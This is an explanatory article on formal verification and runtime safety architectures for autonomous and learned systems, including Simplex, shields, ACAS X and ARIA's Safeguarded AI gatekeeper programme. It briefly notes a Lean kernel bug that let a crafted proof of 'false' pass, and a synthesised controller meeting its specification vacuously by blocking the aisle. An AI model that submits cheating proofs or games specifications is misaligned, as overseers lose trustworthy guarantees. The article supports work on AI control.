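# Principled design and formal verification for trustworthy autonomous AI systems

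## What a formal guarantee about an autonomous system says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system has a stated property in every case that a model of the system and its surroundings allows. Engineers have long applied it to computer chips, operating systems and aircraft software. An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions with little or no human oversight, such as a driverless car, an inspection drone or a software agent that handles a company's purchasing. Many such systems now contain neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

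A hypothetical warehouse delivery robot drives at up to 2 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s², accelerates at no more than 1 m/s², and makes a decision every 0.1 s. A neural network processes its camera images and reports obstacles. The robot learns its routes from experience and chooses its next job itself after each delivery.

Suppose the warehouse manager wants to know how much clear floor the robot needs to stop. A tester would drive it at various speeds, brake, and measure the distance, but twenty such runs would not rule out a longer distance at an untested speed. A proof starts from the equation of motion. A robot that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v covers v²/(2b) metres before it stops. Since v never exceeds 2 m/s and b is 2 m/s², that distance never exceeds 1 m. The robot decides only every 0.1 s, so it may travel up to another 0.2 m before it responds to an obstacle. It therefore always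 stops within 1.2 m. This proof covers all of the infinitely many speeds from zero to the maximum.

If the floor is wet and the wheels can brake at only 1 m/s², the robot needs 2.2 m to stop from top speed. The algebra is still correct, but it applies to a robot that brakes harder than this one can on a wet floor. A test on the wet floor would have exposed the problem in an afternoon because it examines the real machine, though tests can cover only a few situations. A proof covers every situation in a mathematical description of the machine, but that description may not fit the machine.

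### What testing costs

Testing works well where occasional failures are tolerable, but it takes impractically long to show that failures are extremely rare. Suppose failures occur independently at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of running for t hours without a failure is then e^(−λt). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, a tester must run the system without failure for t hours, where t is long enough that a system failing at rate λ would survive only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λt) = 0.05 gives t ≈ 3/λ.

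Showing a failure rate of one in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 failure-free hours, which 34 robots running continuously could accumulate in a year. Civil aviation usually limits catastrophic failures to one in a billion hours. Showing that takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of operation. If one failure occurs during testing, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

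In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center examined ways to shorten the testing. Running many copies at once helps too little. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies would still run for an average of 114 years before the first failure. Extrapolating from the rate at which debugging improves a program doesn't help either. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to the records of six programs and calculated that the last bug that had to be found would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. They found an exception for slow systems. If a program receives one input a day and a tester can try an input in a tenth of a second, 16 months of testing are enough. The warehouse robot, with ten decisions a second, matches their example of a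 fast system, which would need over a million years of testing.

Knowledge from outside the test can reduce the amount of testing needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies a statistical method to autonomous vehicles that starts from limited prior evidence and interprets it as pessimistically as possible. The method can support useful claims, but demonstrating a very low failure rate may still require an infeasible amount of driving.

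All these calculations also depend on future conditions resembling those of the test. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a vehicle that drives a million miles safely, after which human drivers get used to it and start driving more aggressively around it, so the old record no longer applies. The record can also be hard to interpret. When a safety monitor brakes, analysts can't observe what would have happened otherwise, so they have to reconstruct it to judge whether braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that record failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed hazards, and found that such logs can support dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

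A proof does not depend on counting operating hours. The 1.2 m bound holds in the billionth hour as in the first, as long as the brakes deliver 2 m/s². Somebody still has to establish by measurement that they do. If the brakes fail once in 100,000 hours, proving a theorem about the robot's software cannot make its stopping more reliable than that.

### System, environment, specification

The standard formal guarantee is that system S, placed in environment model E, satisfies specification P. Logicians write this as S ∥ E ⊨ P, where the double bar means that S and E run together and the turnstile means "satisfies". For the robot, S describes the motors, the control program and the trained network. E describes how slippery the floor can get, how fast people can walk and how the camera can distort the scene. P is a precise requirement, for instance that the robot never touches a person while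 it is moving. The guarantee covers every course of events that S and E can produce together. Some guarantees are probabilistic and put an upper limit on the chance of a violation.

The verifier is the program or procedure that establishes the claim. If the claim holds, a good verifier produces a certificate, a mathematical object such as a proof that is hard to find but that another program can check mechanically. If the claim is false, the verifier usually produces a counterexample, a sequence of events that ends in a violation. Often it produces neither, either because it runs out of time or memory or because no algorithm can settle every case for sufficiently rich models of machines that mix software with continuous motion. Dalrymple and colleagues build their proposal for "guaranteed safe AI" on this scheme and call E the "world model".

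A guarantee can be true but worthless. For example, a robot that never leaves its charging dock satisfies "never touch a person while moving". If E contains contradictory assumptions, no course of events satisfies them, so every specification holds trivially. If E leaves out wet floors, the guarantee doesn't cover them. Readers therefore learn very little from hearing that a robot has been "verified" unless they also know E and P.

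### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not check. For the robot, it includes the environment model, the specification, the brakes, the processor, and the match between the mathematical S and the physical robot. *What the Proofs Assume* lists the trusted base of the seL4 operating-system kernel, with entries as specific as 340 lines of hand-written assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code. Because the list is short, a sceptic can examine each entry instead of doubting the whole system.

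A formal guarantee also depends on the program that checks the proof. Lean, a widely used proof assistant, accepts a proof only if its kernel, a small core program, confirms each step. In the slides for *Lean* (2026), its chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, writes: "You only need to trust the small kernel." Outsiders can write their own kernels, and the slides list several. A disagreement between two kernels exposes bugs that checking with either one alone would miss.

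In July 2026 the project repaired the official kernel twice within a week. On the 22nd, it fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). On the 28th, it fixed another, which Ramana Kumar had discovered (Lean, 2026). This second bug made the kernel skip a check on certain definitions, so a specially written program could make it accept a proof of "false", from which any theorem follows. Kumar used it to "refute" the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that an independent checker, nanoda, also accepted the refutation. The *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* attributes this to an unrelated bug in a week-old version of nanoda.

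The postmortem traces this bug to a programming error, not to a flaw in Lean's logic. An author could trigger it only by bypassing the part of Lean that normally screens definitions, and an honest author would be unlikely to do so by accident. The bug matters more when a proof comes from a person or AI system with a reason to cheat.

Errors elsewhere in the trusted base are the more common danger. In April 2026 the post *who watches the watchers* reported on an attempt to break lean-zip, a file-compression program with proofs in Lean, by feeding it malformed files. A 156-byte file corrupted memory through a bug in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that the proofs assumed to be correct. A second bug, in a part of the archive reader that had no specification, let a crafted file crash the program. The attempt did not break the proved code. The seL4 developers likewise advise anyone worried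 about their proof to worry about its assumptions before the checker.

### Four methods of proof

**Model checking** explores every state that a model can reach and returns the path to any state that violates the specification. It suits the robot's job-picking logic, which has only a few modes and a coarse battery reading. But the number of possible states doubles with each yes-or-no variable added. Ten such variables allow 1,024 states, and 300 allow more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

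In a **deductive proof**, a person, or increasingly an AI system, writes a logical argument and a proof assistant checks its steps. The proof can cover infinite ranges such as "every speed up to 2 m/s" because it doesn't check cases one by one, but finding the argument takes work.

**Automated constraint solving** proves a property by showing that it has no counterexample. The engineer gives a solver the model and the opposite of the desired property, and the solver looks for values that make both true. For example, it might look for a speed v between 0 and 2 for which v²/4 exceeds 1. If the solver establishes that no such speed exists, it has proved that v²/4 never exceeds 1 in that range. Solvers of this kind are called SMT solvers, and a well-known one is Z3, which de Moura created before Lean.

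**Abstract interpretation** runs a program on ranges of values, always rounding outwards. If the robot's speed is between 0 and 2 m/s and it can gain 0.1 m/s in one decision interval, the range becomes 0 to 2.1 m/s before the speed limiter acts. Because it rounds outwards, the analysis misses no real violation, but it can raise false alarms. For example, if x lies between 0 and 2, simple range arithmetic puts x − x between −2 and 2, although the answer is always 0.

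Engineers commonly combine these methods, and they still test the system. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for catching space debris. Its developers wrote 20 requirements and combined proofs about the software with monitoring of the arm during operation. Trials on a physical testbed then showed that the hardware fell short of some requirements that had appeared satisfied in simulation.

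### Why a learning, goal-setting agent is harder

Verification developed around systems whose designers knew in advance the whole program and most of what could happen to it. Formal-methods researchers group the difficulties that AI adds under five challenges.

The environment is the most obvious case. A device driver interacts with the outside world through a defined interface, whereas the robot observes it through a camera, in a building where people do as they please. If E cautiously includes anything a person might conceivably do, someone can always step out 10 cm in front of a moving robot, so the verifier reports only that a collision is possible. Narrowing E makes the results useful again but risks excluding something that happens.

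Specification is the next challenge, because nobody can write a formula over pixels that is true exactly when the picture contains a person. One alternative is to specify the behaviour of the whole robot, such as the distance it keeps, and derive from that what the camera network must deliver.

Learned components are themselves hard to verify because of their size. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256^1,800,000 different values, a number with over four million digits, and a network may pass each image through millions of trained parameters. The robot also keeps learning its routes, so the S in last month's proof may no longer match the robot now in use.

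Computing power also limits verification. Even a well-posed question about the robot involves software, continuous motion and chance, and verifiers that handle one of these well often handle the combination badly. The usual remedy is to split the problem into parts, but each part then needs a specification, including the camera network, which nobody knows how to specify.

The remaining challenge is to build systems that are correct by construction. Chip designers can verify their work between the steps that turn a description into a circuit. Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters to fit examples, without a comparable series of steps to verify. Unless the training method enforces a property, the designer finds out afterwards whether the network has it.

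An agent that sets its own goals makes these problems worse. Foster (2026) writes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." A conventional controller's policy, the rule that maps situations to actions, exists before the machine runs, so engineers can inspect it. An agent built on a large general-purpose model generates its policy while it runs. Engineers therefore have to verify a generator of policies, and a guarantee has to hold for every policy it might produce. Foster considers a direct proof of such a guarantee either intractable or possible only in a vacuous form, and would instead enforce the guarantee with a smaller mechanism outside the generator.

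### The layers of an agent

Dividing the agent into layers helps because different methods suit different layers. In the robot, perception turns camera images into a list of obstacles. A higher layer chooses the next goal, which is either one of the parcels or the charging dock. Planning finds a route to that goal, and control sets the motors and brakes every 0.1 s. The software and hardware beneath these layers carry out the commands. Salako and Muhammad describe much the same chain for a driverless car, from sensing through planning to control, though a passenger usually chooses the car's destination.

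Engineers connect the layers through assumptions and guarantees. The control layer guarantees that the robot stops before any stationary obstacle, on the assumption that perception reports the obstacle at least 1.2 m ahead and that the hardware applies the brakes on time. Perception and hardware then have to guarantee what control assumes. The control guarantee can be proved, but the evidence for the camera network may be only a measured error rate. If the network misses one obstacle in 10,000, the robot hits that obstacle even though the theorem about control is still true. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that how to combine such different kinds of evidence into a single level of confidence is an open question.

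A robot can choose its goals badly even when it perceives, plans and brakes without error. For example, it might accept one delivery after another until its battery runs out in a fire exit. Ruling this out requires a specification that covers jobs and battery charge, which the stopping argument does not provide. The 1.2 m bound still holds whichever job the robot picks, because its derivation does not depend on the job.

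## Designing the system so that a small part carries the guarantee

The robot's learned route planner may have millions of parameters, and nobody knows how to prove much about it. The warehouse manager doesn't need such a proof, because a designer can let the planner propose any movement and put a small program between it and the wheels that blocks every command after which the robot could no longer stop in time. Engineers then only have to prove properties of the small program, the brakes and the robot's motion. The guarantee still holds if somebody trains the planner badly or retrains it overnight.

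Engineers had this idea before they used neural networks to control machines. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* describes a hospital pump that gives a patient more morphine at the press of a button. Nobody can verify the patient's behavior, so the pump has to be safe however the patient uses the button. Similarly, an airliner's autopilot meets Level A, the strictest level of the aviation software standard DO-178B, but takes steering commands from a guidance system so complex that engineers can certify it only to Level C.

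### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the general pattern, called the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 article. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system "retains the safety of the first while gaining the features of the second."

Sha illustrates the principle with an example in which engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They run the fast program in its own virtual machine, where a small verified component lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. When the fast program finishes, the component checks in a single pass whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program doesn't finish before a timer runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is therefore always correct, whatever the fast program does.

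A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody can say whether it is correct. Simplex therefore checks where the command would lead. In every cycle:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. A decision module works out which states the machine could reach before the next decision if it carried out that command.
3. If the simple, verified controller could still keep the machine safe from all of those states, the module passes the command on.
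4. Otherwise the simple controller takes over, and it keeps control until the advanced controller's proposals pass the check again.

The safety proof is a short induction. The recoverable region is the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. The machine starts in this region. The module accepts a command only after checking that it will keep the machine in the region. When the module rejects a command, the machine is still in the region, and the simple controller keeps it there. The machine therefore never leaves the region, however the advanced controller chooses its commands.

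The argument depends on keeping the two controllers separate. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the decision module, and that the simple controller always runs on time. On the robot, the guarantee would fail if the planner could overwrite the braking program's memory or keep the processor so busy that braking came late.

The Boeing 777 uses a similar design. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software Boeing developed for it, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. However, confidence in the simpler secondary controller comes from more than 25 years of service rather than from the proof a formal guarantee would need.

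### The robot's switching rule

The robot's simple controller brakes fully and stays on the current path. For a stationary obstacle, the recoverable region contains every state in which the distance d to the obstacle is greater than the braking distance, v²/(2b). The decision module needs a stricter test, because a robot that accelerates now will be faster and closer to the obstacle when the module next runs.

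Suppose the module allows full acceleration A for one cycle of length e. During the cycle the robot travels e·v + A·e²/2 and reaches a speed of v + A·e. It then needs a further (v + A·e)²/(2b) to stop. Adding the two distances and collecting terms gives the switching rule. The robot may accelerate only if

d > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(A·e²/2 + e·v).

The warehouse robot has b = 2 m/s², A = 1 m/s² and e = 0.1 s. At its top speed of 2 m/s, the first term is 1 m and the second is 1.5 × 0.205 m, for a total of 1.31 m. At 1 m/s the robot needs only 0.41 m. The earlier figure of 1.2 m was based on the assumption that a robot at top speed would not accelerate further before it braked. The new rule allows for it to reach 2.1 m/s, so the guarantee no longer depends on the speed limiter.

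*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) contains a machine-checked proof of this rule for robots that drive forward along circular arcs. In the model, a controller repeatedly chooses one of three actions. It may always brake, it may stay put if it has already stopped, and it may accelerate along a new curve if the rule permits. The proof shows that d > v²/(2b) holds at the start and after every pass through this loop. A, b and e remain symbols, so a single theorem covers all robots of this type. For a wet floor, where b is 1 m/s², the engineer substitutes that value and gets 2.41 m. Any planner may choose the curves, as long as a monitor checks each choice against the rule while the robot drives.

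The rule holds only under assumptions that have to be established by measurement and engineering. The brakes must deliver at least b. The module must run at least once every e seconds, because it can't brake if it hangs. And d must be correct. If the range sensor can overstate distances by 10 cm, the designer can add 10 cm to the rule, but no margin helps when a neural network processing camera images fails to report the obstacle. With a laser scanner that measures distances to surrounding surfaces directly, the guarantee would not depend on the neural network. If the module relies on the camera network instead, the guarantee depends on that network too, however small and well proved the module is.

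If a person may approach at speed V, the rule must also add the distance the person covers before the robot stops, V·(e + (v + A·e)/b). At a brisk walk of 1.5 m/s, this adds 1.73 m at the robot's top speed, for a total of 3.03 m. The guarantee is also weaker, because it rules out contact only while the robot is moving, and a person can still walk into a stationary robot. Roboticists call this passive safety. A stronger version, passive friendly safety, also leaves the other party enough room to stop, which requires assumptions about how quickly they react and brake.

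### Shields for agents that learn

A reinforcement learning agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually comes to prefer the actions that earn more, so it may have to do something harmful to find out that it is harmful. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proposed putting a shield around the agent both during and after training. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or check the agent's choices and replace only the unsafe ones.

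For the stopping rule, a person worked out the recoverable region by algebra, whereas for a shield, an algorithm computes it from a safety specification in temporal logic and a simplified, finite model of the environment. The algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the environment makes a move, the system replies, and the system loses if it ever enters a forbidden state. It first discards the forbidden states, then discards every state in which the environment can make a move after which no reply keeps the system among the remaining states. It repeats the second step until no more states can be discarded. The remaining states form the winning region, and the shield allows any action that keeps the system inside it.

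In a crude model, the robot is in a corridor that ends in a wall. It moves between 0 and 3 cells per turn and can change its speed by at most one cell per turn. If it has just moved at speed 3 and has two free cells ahead, it can slow to 2 and avoid a crash on the next turn, but then it has no free cells left and must move at least one more. The algorithm discards the state with speed 2 and no free cells on its first pass, and the state with speed 3 and two free cells on its second. The resulting shield also stops a robot with speed 2 and four free cells from speeding up. Speeding up wouldn't cause an immediate crash, but it would leave the robot at speed 3 with one free cell, and the robot would crash on the next turn.

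The shield allows every action that stays in the winning region, so it interferes as little as the model permits, but a coarse model still makes it interfere too much. If each cell is a metre long, the shield may brake the robot almost a metre early. Shorter cells reduce this problem but make the game larger. The size of the learned part matters much less for computing the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the amount of computation depends on the specification and the simplified model. Details of the world that are irrelevant to safety add nothing to it, so an agent that processes millions of pixels may need only a small shield.

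These shields enforce safety properties, which a finite sequence of events can violate. They do not ensure that the agent ever gets anything done. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repairs the specification so that the shielded agent can still make progress. Requirements can also change, for instance when a supervisor closes part of the warehouse floor. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) develops shields for specifications whose parameters change while the agent is running.

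### Checking an existing system: ACAS X

Engineers can also apply the method to a system that was not designed with proof in mind. ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed for airliners, advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft, for example by climbing at 1,500 feet per minute or by not descending. It bases its advice on a huge table of scores, which the designers computed by optimising a probabilistic model to keep both collisions and unnecessary alerts rare.

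Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked with the development team to find out when the system's advice was safe. They defined a collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Because it was infeasible to verify every entry in the table directly, they derived a formula for each piece of advice that describes the positions and speeds from which following it avoids a collision. They proved the formulas correct with a theorem prover and then compared them with the table at all 648,591,384,375 of its grid points.

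Assuming that pilots take three seconds to react, 97.7% of the points were either safe or had no advice that the researchers could prove safe. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the table gave unproved advice although provably safe advice was available. In one case, the two aircraft would have passed each other safely, but the table's advice that one pilot stop climbing put them on course to collide about 20 seconds later. A major cause was an inaccurate estimate of timing in the table, which the developers began improving.

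Most of the 15 billion points do not reveal errors of this kind, because the comparison assumed that the pilot follows the first advice forever, whereas ACAS X can revise its advice every second. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, therefore proved a second set of formulas, which accept advice that is unsafe by itself if a later correction can still prevent the collision. This reduced the count to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed pilot reaction time and acceleration. They also report that the developers' simulations had independently found the dangerous instruction to stop climbing. Unlike simulation, however, the proof could also identify regions where the advice was safe throughout.

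These results do not prove that ACAS X prevents collisions. The theorems assume perfect sensors, a single other aircraft and straight flight paths. In flight, the system also interpolates between grid points, and the interpolated scores can favour advice that is not the best at any of the surrounding points, so Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison with the table a thorough test rather than a verification. Later work has removed some of the limits. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats the encounter as a game, so the other aircraft no longer has to keep a constant velocity. Researchers have also compressed such tables into neural networks, including the ACAS Xu networks discussed in the section on verifying neural networks.

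The formulas remain valid when the table changes because the proofs never refer to it. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) stresses that all the original safety models depend on the definition of the region where advice is safe. That definition has two equivalent forms. One quantifies over all future times, which makes the proof easier, and the other is explicit arithmetic, which a computer can evaluate billions of times.

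In 2015 the researchers were discussing with the developers how to build the formulas into ACAS X. One option was to check each piece of advice in flight and replace it if it fell outside the region where it had been proved safe, which would make ACAS X a shielded system. This would provide strong guarantees but add another decision component to the aircraft.

### Building the whole controller from its specification

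The game that produces a shield can also produce a complete controller. In reactive synthesis, an algorithm solves the game and selects one winning reply for each situation. The resulting controller satisfies the specification by construction, so engineers don't have to write one by hand and then verify it. If no winning strategy exists, the requirements are impossible to meet in the modelled environment, and the engineers learn this before building anything.

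Computation is the main limit on synthesis. For specifications in full linear temporal logic, a standard language for statements such as "always" and "eventually", the worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the specification. Synthesis is much faster for GR(1), a restricted language in which the system must meet its guarantees only as long as the environment meets stated assumptions. The running time still grows polynomially with the number of states, though, so large models are impractical, as they are for model checking. Alshiekh and colleagues add that synthesis needs a faithful, precise model of the physical world, which is hard to obtain and makes the computation heavier.

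The specification also has to contain everything that matters. Suppose it requires the robot to keep making deliveries provided that the aisle keeps becoming free. A synthesised controller may park the robot across the aisle, so that the aisle never becomes free and the robot meets the specification without making any more deliveries. A designer can add a rule to prevent this, but other requirements are hard to write as rules, such as smooth driving and the preferences of individual passengers. For driverless cars, Alshiekh and colleagues propose that the synthesised part enforce lanes, red lights and speed limits, and that the learner handle the rest.

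### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend guarantees of this kind from collisions to the harms that powerful, general AI systems could cause. A system counts as "guaranteed safe" under their definition if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that meets three conditions:

- The specification expresses the level of risk that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
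- The verifier shows, by a proof, a bound on a probability or a comparable assurance, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.
- The world model covers all future effects of the system that are relevant to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of including too much.

The definition does not specify how developers build the AI. No one needs to understand its inner workings if the verifier can establish that its outputs are safe.

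Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three components. World models start at level 0, where the assumptions are implicit in the training data. At level 3 they are causal models that human experts have fully audited, and at level 5 no model is necessary because the specification holds in every possible world. Specifications range from none to a complete account of everything people might want, at level 7. Verifiers range from those that give no quantitative guarantee to those that give a sound bound on the probability of failure, at level 9, and a proof short enough for people to read, at level 10. Dalrymple and colleagues regard only verifier levels 8 and above as strong guarantees.

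The proof that the robot stops is rated level 9 or 10 for its verifier but only level 3 for its specification, the level for hand-written rules about limited properties. A proof can therefore have a highly rated verifier and still establish only a very modest property. A specification that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would be much stronger, but nobody knows how to write it formally.

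Dalrymple and colleagues quantify how uncertainty about the world model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably satisfies the specification for n steps does so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The warehouse robot makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If ε is one in 10,000, the formula gives a lower bound of only 2.7% on the probability of a safe hour. If ε is one in a billion, the bound is 99.996%. Whether anyone can model the open world that accurately is in dispute, as the section on modelling the world explains.

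In their example, a driverless car must meet its full specification in a stated set of traffic scenarios. Monitors check during the journey that the scenario assumptions still hold. If they fail, a backup system takes over and maintains a smaller core specification under weaker assumptions. The car switches to the backup as in Simplex, but it does so when the modelling assumptions fail as well as when a command is dangerous.

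In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) turned the proposal into a research programme built around a "gatekeeper", an AI system that works out the real-world consequences of another, autonomous AI and ensures that it operates only within agreed limits. Existing AI models would do most of the work. They would help experts write the world model and the specification, which teams of people would audit. They would also search for proofs, which a verified program would check. A further training process would turn a powerful model into a network that is easier to verify. Simplex and shielding can leave the learned part unchanged, but this plan would also change it.

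### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) published Dalrymple's plan as the thesis of a programme that it now backs with £59 million. The programme had three strands: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning, and applications such as balancing electricity grids. The machine-learning strand was to demonstrate, in simulation, a learned controller that had proven bounds on its risk and outperformed controllers without such bounds.

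The plan also depended on cooperation between rival developers. Dalrymple used a simplified game-theoretic model to argue that they could rationally agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. The research would have to take less than 15 years and yield more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI along the way. The programme was meant to persuade developers that both conditions were achievable.

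In November 2025, close to the application deadline, ARIA abandoned its search for a team to lead the main phase of the machine-learning strand. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that each new frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. Many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop seemed likely to arrive soon without it, and Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected.

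Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she reports that ARIA moved the £18 million intended for machine learning into the tools strand. She also judges that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become "less likely", and redirects the programme towards making society more resilient. The thesis gives little argument for this judgement, but ARIA's web page for the programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, offers a likely reason. The applications strand was meant to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat interface. According to ARIA, rapid progress has since disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not be made openly available. An agreement to keep such systems behind gatekeepers would be too late once they are openly available.

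ARIA changed course without testing the central technical claim of the machine-learning strand, so its decision is not evidence that learned controllers cannot carry useful guarantees. However, the programme no longer has a dedicated team trying to show that they can. ARIA is instead putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, which will test whether AI can help to produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. One aim is to contain AI agents, which again means proving properties of a conventional component around the learned one.

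### What the designs cost and where they fail

Each design gives up some performance to guard against rare events. When a person stands 1.5 m away, the warehouse robot may accelerate only while its speed is below about 1.1 m/s, since the person might suddenly walk straight towards it. Most people won't, so in a busy warehouse the robot often moves more slowly than it needs to. A designer can recover some speed with better brakes or a shorter decision cycle, or by justifying a lower value for V. In ACAS X, strictly enforcing the first set of formulas would rule out much advice that the system could safely correct later, and pilots would receive more disruptive instructions.

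Simplex sacrifices the most performance when the simple controller is much worse than the advanced one and often has to take over. A shield can do better because it may replace an unsafe action with any safe one instead of always braking, but somebody has to build a finite model and solve the game first. Synthesis gives up the benefits of learning unless the designer adds a learner. Gatekeepers would require the most work, because people would have to write and audit a world model for each application. The 5% threshold in Dalrymple's thesis indicates how much economic value he was prepared to forgo.

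All these designs fail when something happens that the model excludes. They can also fail inside the model if no safe fallback exists. Braking suits the robot because a stationary robot is usually harmless, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Jeannin and colleagues found no available advice that met their proved conditions at between 10 and 14 billion of the ACAS X grid points, depending on the assumptions about pilots. Some of these encounters might still end well, because the conditions are stricter than necessary. No advice can help in others, such as when two aircraft are flying head-on at the same height and are already too close to manoeuvre.

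A shield or switching rule keeps the system out of such states, so it has to intervene while a safe action still exists. If the system starts in one, the designer has to weaken the specification, improve the hardware or find evidence for narrower assumptions about the environment. An unmodelled event can also push the system into such a state. If a pallet falls 0.5 m in front of the robot at top speed, the robot will hit it. Full braking still helps by reducing the impact speed from 2 m/s to 1.4 m/s, but the theorem about avoiding contact doesn't distinguish between a slower collision and a faster one, so the designer needs a second specification that ranks the bad outcomes.

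Software agents often have no equivalent of the brake. A purchasing agent that halts after paying a supplier but before recording the payment may cause the company to pay twice. The designer has to make such steps reversible or check them before they begin, which is one purpose of the permission rules covered in the section on goals and plans.

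## Writing down what the system must and must not do

A shield blocks only the actions its specification rules out, and a proof establishes only what its specification states. A warehouse manager may want a robot that delivers parcels without hurting anyone, but a verifier can't check "delivers" or "hurting" until somebody turns them into statements that are either true or false of each possible run of the robot.

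### Two requirements in temporal logic

A run is an endless sequence of states, one for each of the robot's decisions. In every state, basic facts such as "moving", "touching" (a person) and "delivered" are either true or false. Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines such facts with "and", "or" and "not" and adds operators for time. G p, read "always p", means that p is true now and in every later state. F p, read "eventually p", means that p is true now or in at least one later state. The manager's two wishes become:

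- G ¬(moving ∧ touching): the robot never touches a person while it is moving.
- F delivered: the robot eventually delivers the parcel.

The first requirement allows a robot that never leaves its dock. The second excludes that robot, but a robot could meet both by delivering one parcel and then parking permanently. The engineer might write G(accepted → F delivered) for every parcel, to require a delivery after each acceptance. A robot that turns down every job still meets this requirement, because "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. To rule it out, the engineer can add GF offered → GF accepted. GF p means that p is true infinitely often, so the robot has to keep accepting jobs as long as people keep offering them.

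The order of the operators changes the meaning. GF docked describes a robot that keeps returning to its charger, whereas FG docked describes one that eventually returns to its charger and stays there.

### Safety and liveness

The "always" requirement is a safety property, like those that shields enforce, so a finite recording is enough to show a violation. The "eventually" requirement is a liveness property, and no finite recording can show a violation because the parcel might still arrive after the recording ends. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved in 1985 that every property of single runs is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

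A monitor can therefore catch safety violations as they happen, but it can never detect that a liveness property has failed. Liveness properties are also weak, since a delivery in a hundred years would satisfy F delivered. Engineers often add a deadline for this reason. "Delivered within ten minutes", or 6,000 decisions, is a safety property, because a ten-minute recording is enough to show whether it was met. The deadline may be impossible to meet if somebody leaves a pallet in the aisle for an hour. As in GR(1), the engineer can make the requirement depend on an assumption about the environment, for example that no aisle stays blocked for more than two minutes.

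### Limits on probability, and who sets them

No engineer can promise that brakes never fail, so many specifications limit the probability of harm instead. They need to state whether the limit applies to each delivery, to a robot over a year, or to the whole fleet. A one-in-a-million chance of hitting someone per delivery, at 100 deliveries a day, gives one robot a 3.6% chance of a collision in a year and a fleet of 50 an 84% chance of at least one. A limit on the average risk can also permit a high risk to a small group. If one encounter in 20,000 involves a wheelchair user, a robot that hits every wheelchair user and nobody else meets a limit of one collision in 10,000 encounters. A designer can prevent this by setting a separate limit for each group or by requiring the limit to hold in every situation the environment model allows.

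An acceptable level of risk can't be derived mathematically. For work in general, Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards a yearly risk of death of one in a million as broadly acceptable, and sets the upper limit of tolerable risk at about one in 1,000 for workers and one in 10,000 for the public. If a warehouse worker spends 2,000 hours a year near robots, one in a million a year comes to one in two billion per hour, which is stricter than the usual limit for catastrophic failures in aviation. One in 1,000 a year comes to one in two million per hour.

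A regulator can set the outer limit, and the company can choose a stricter one if it accepts slower robots. The workers bear the risk but may have no say in either decision. Without the collective deliberation that Dalrymple and colleagues call for, whichever engineer enters the number in the formula may end up making the decision.

### Specifications as training rewards

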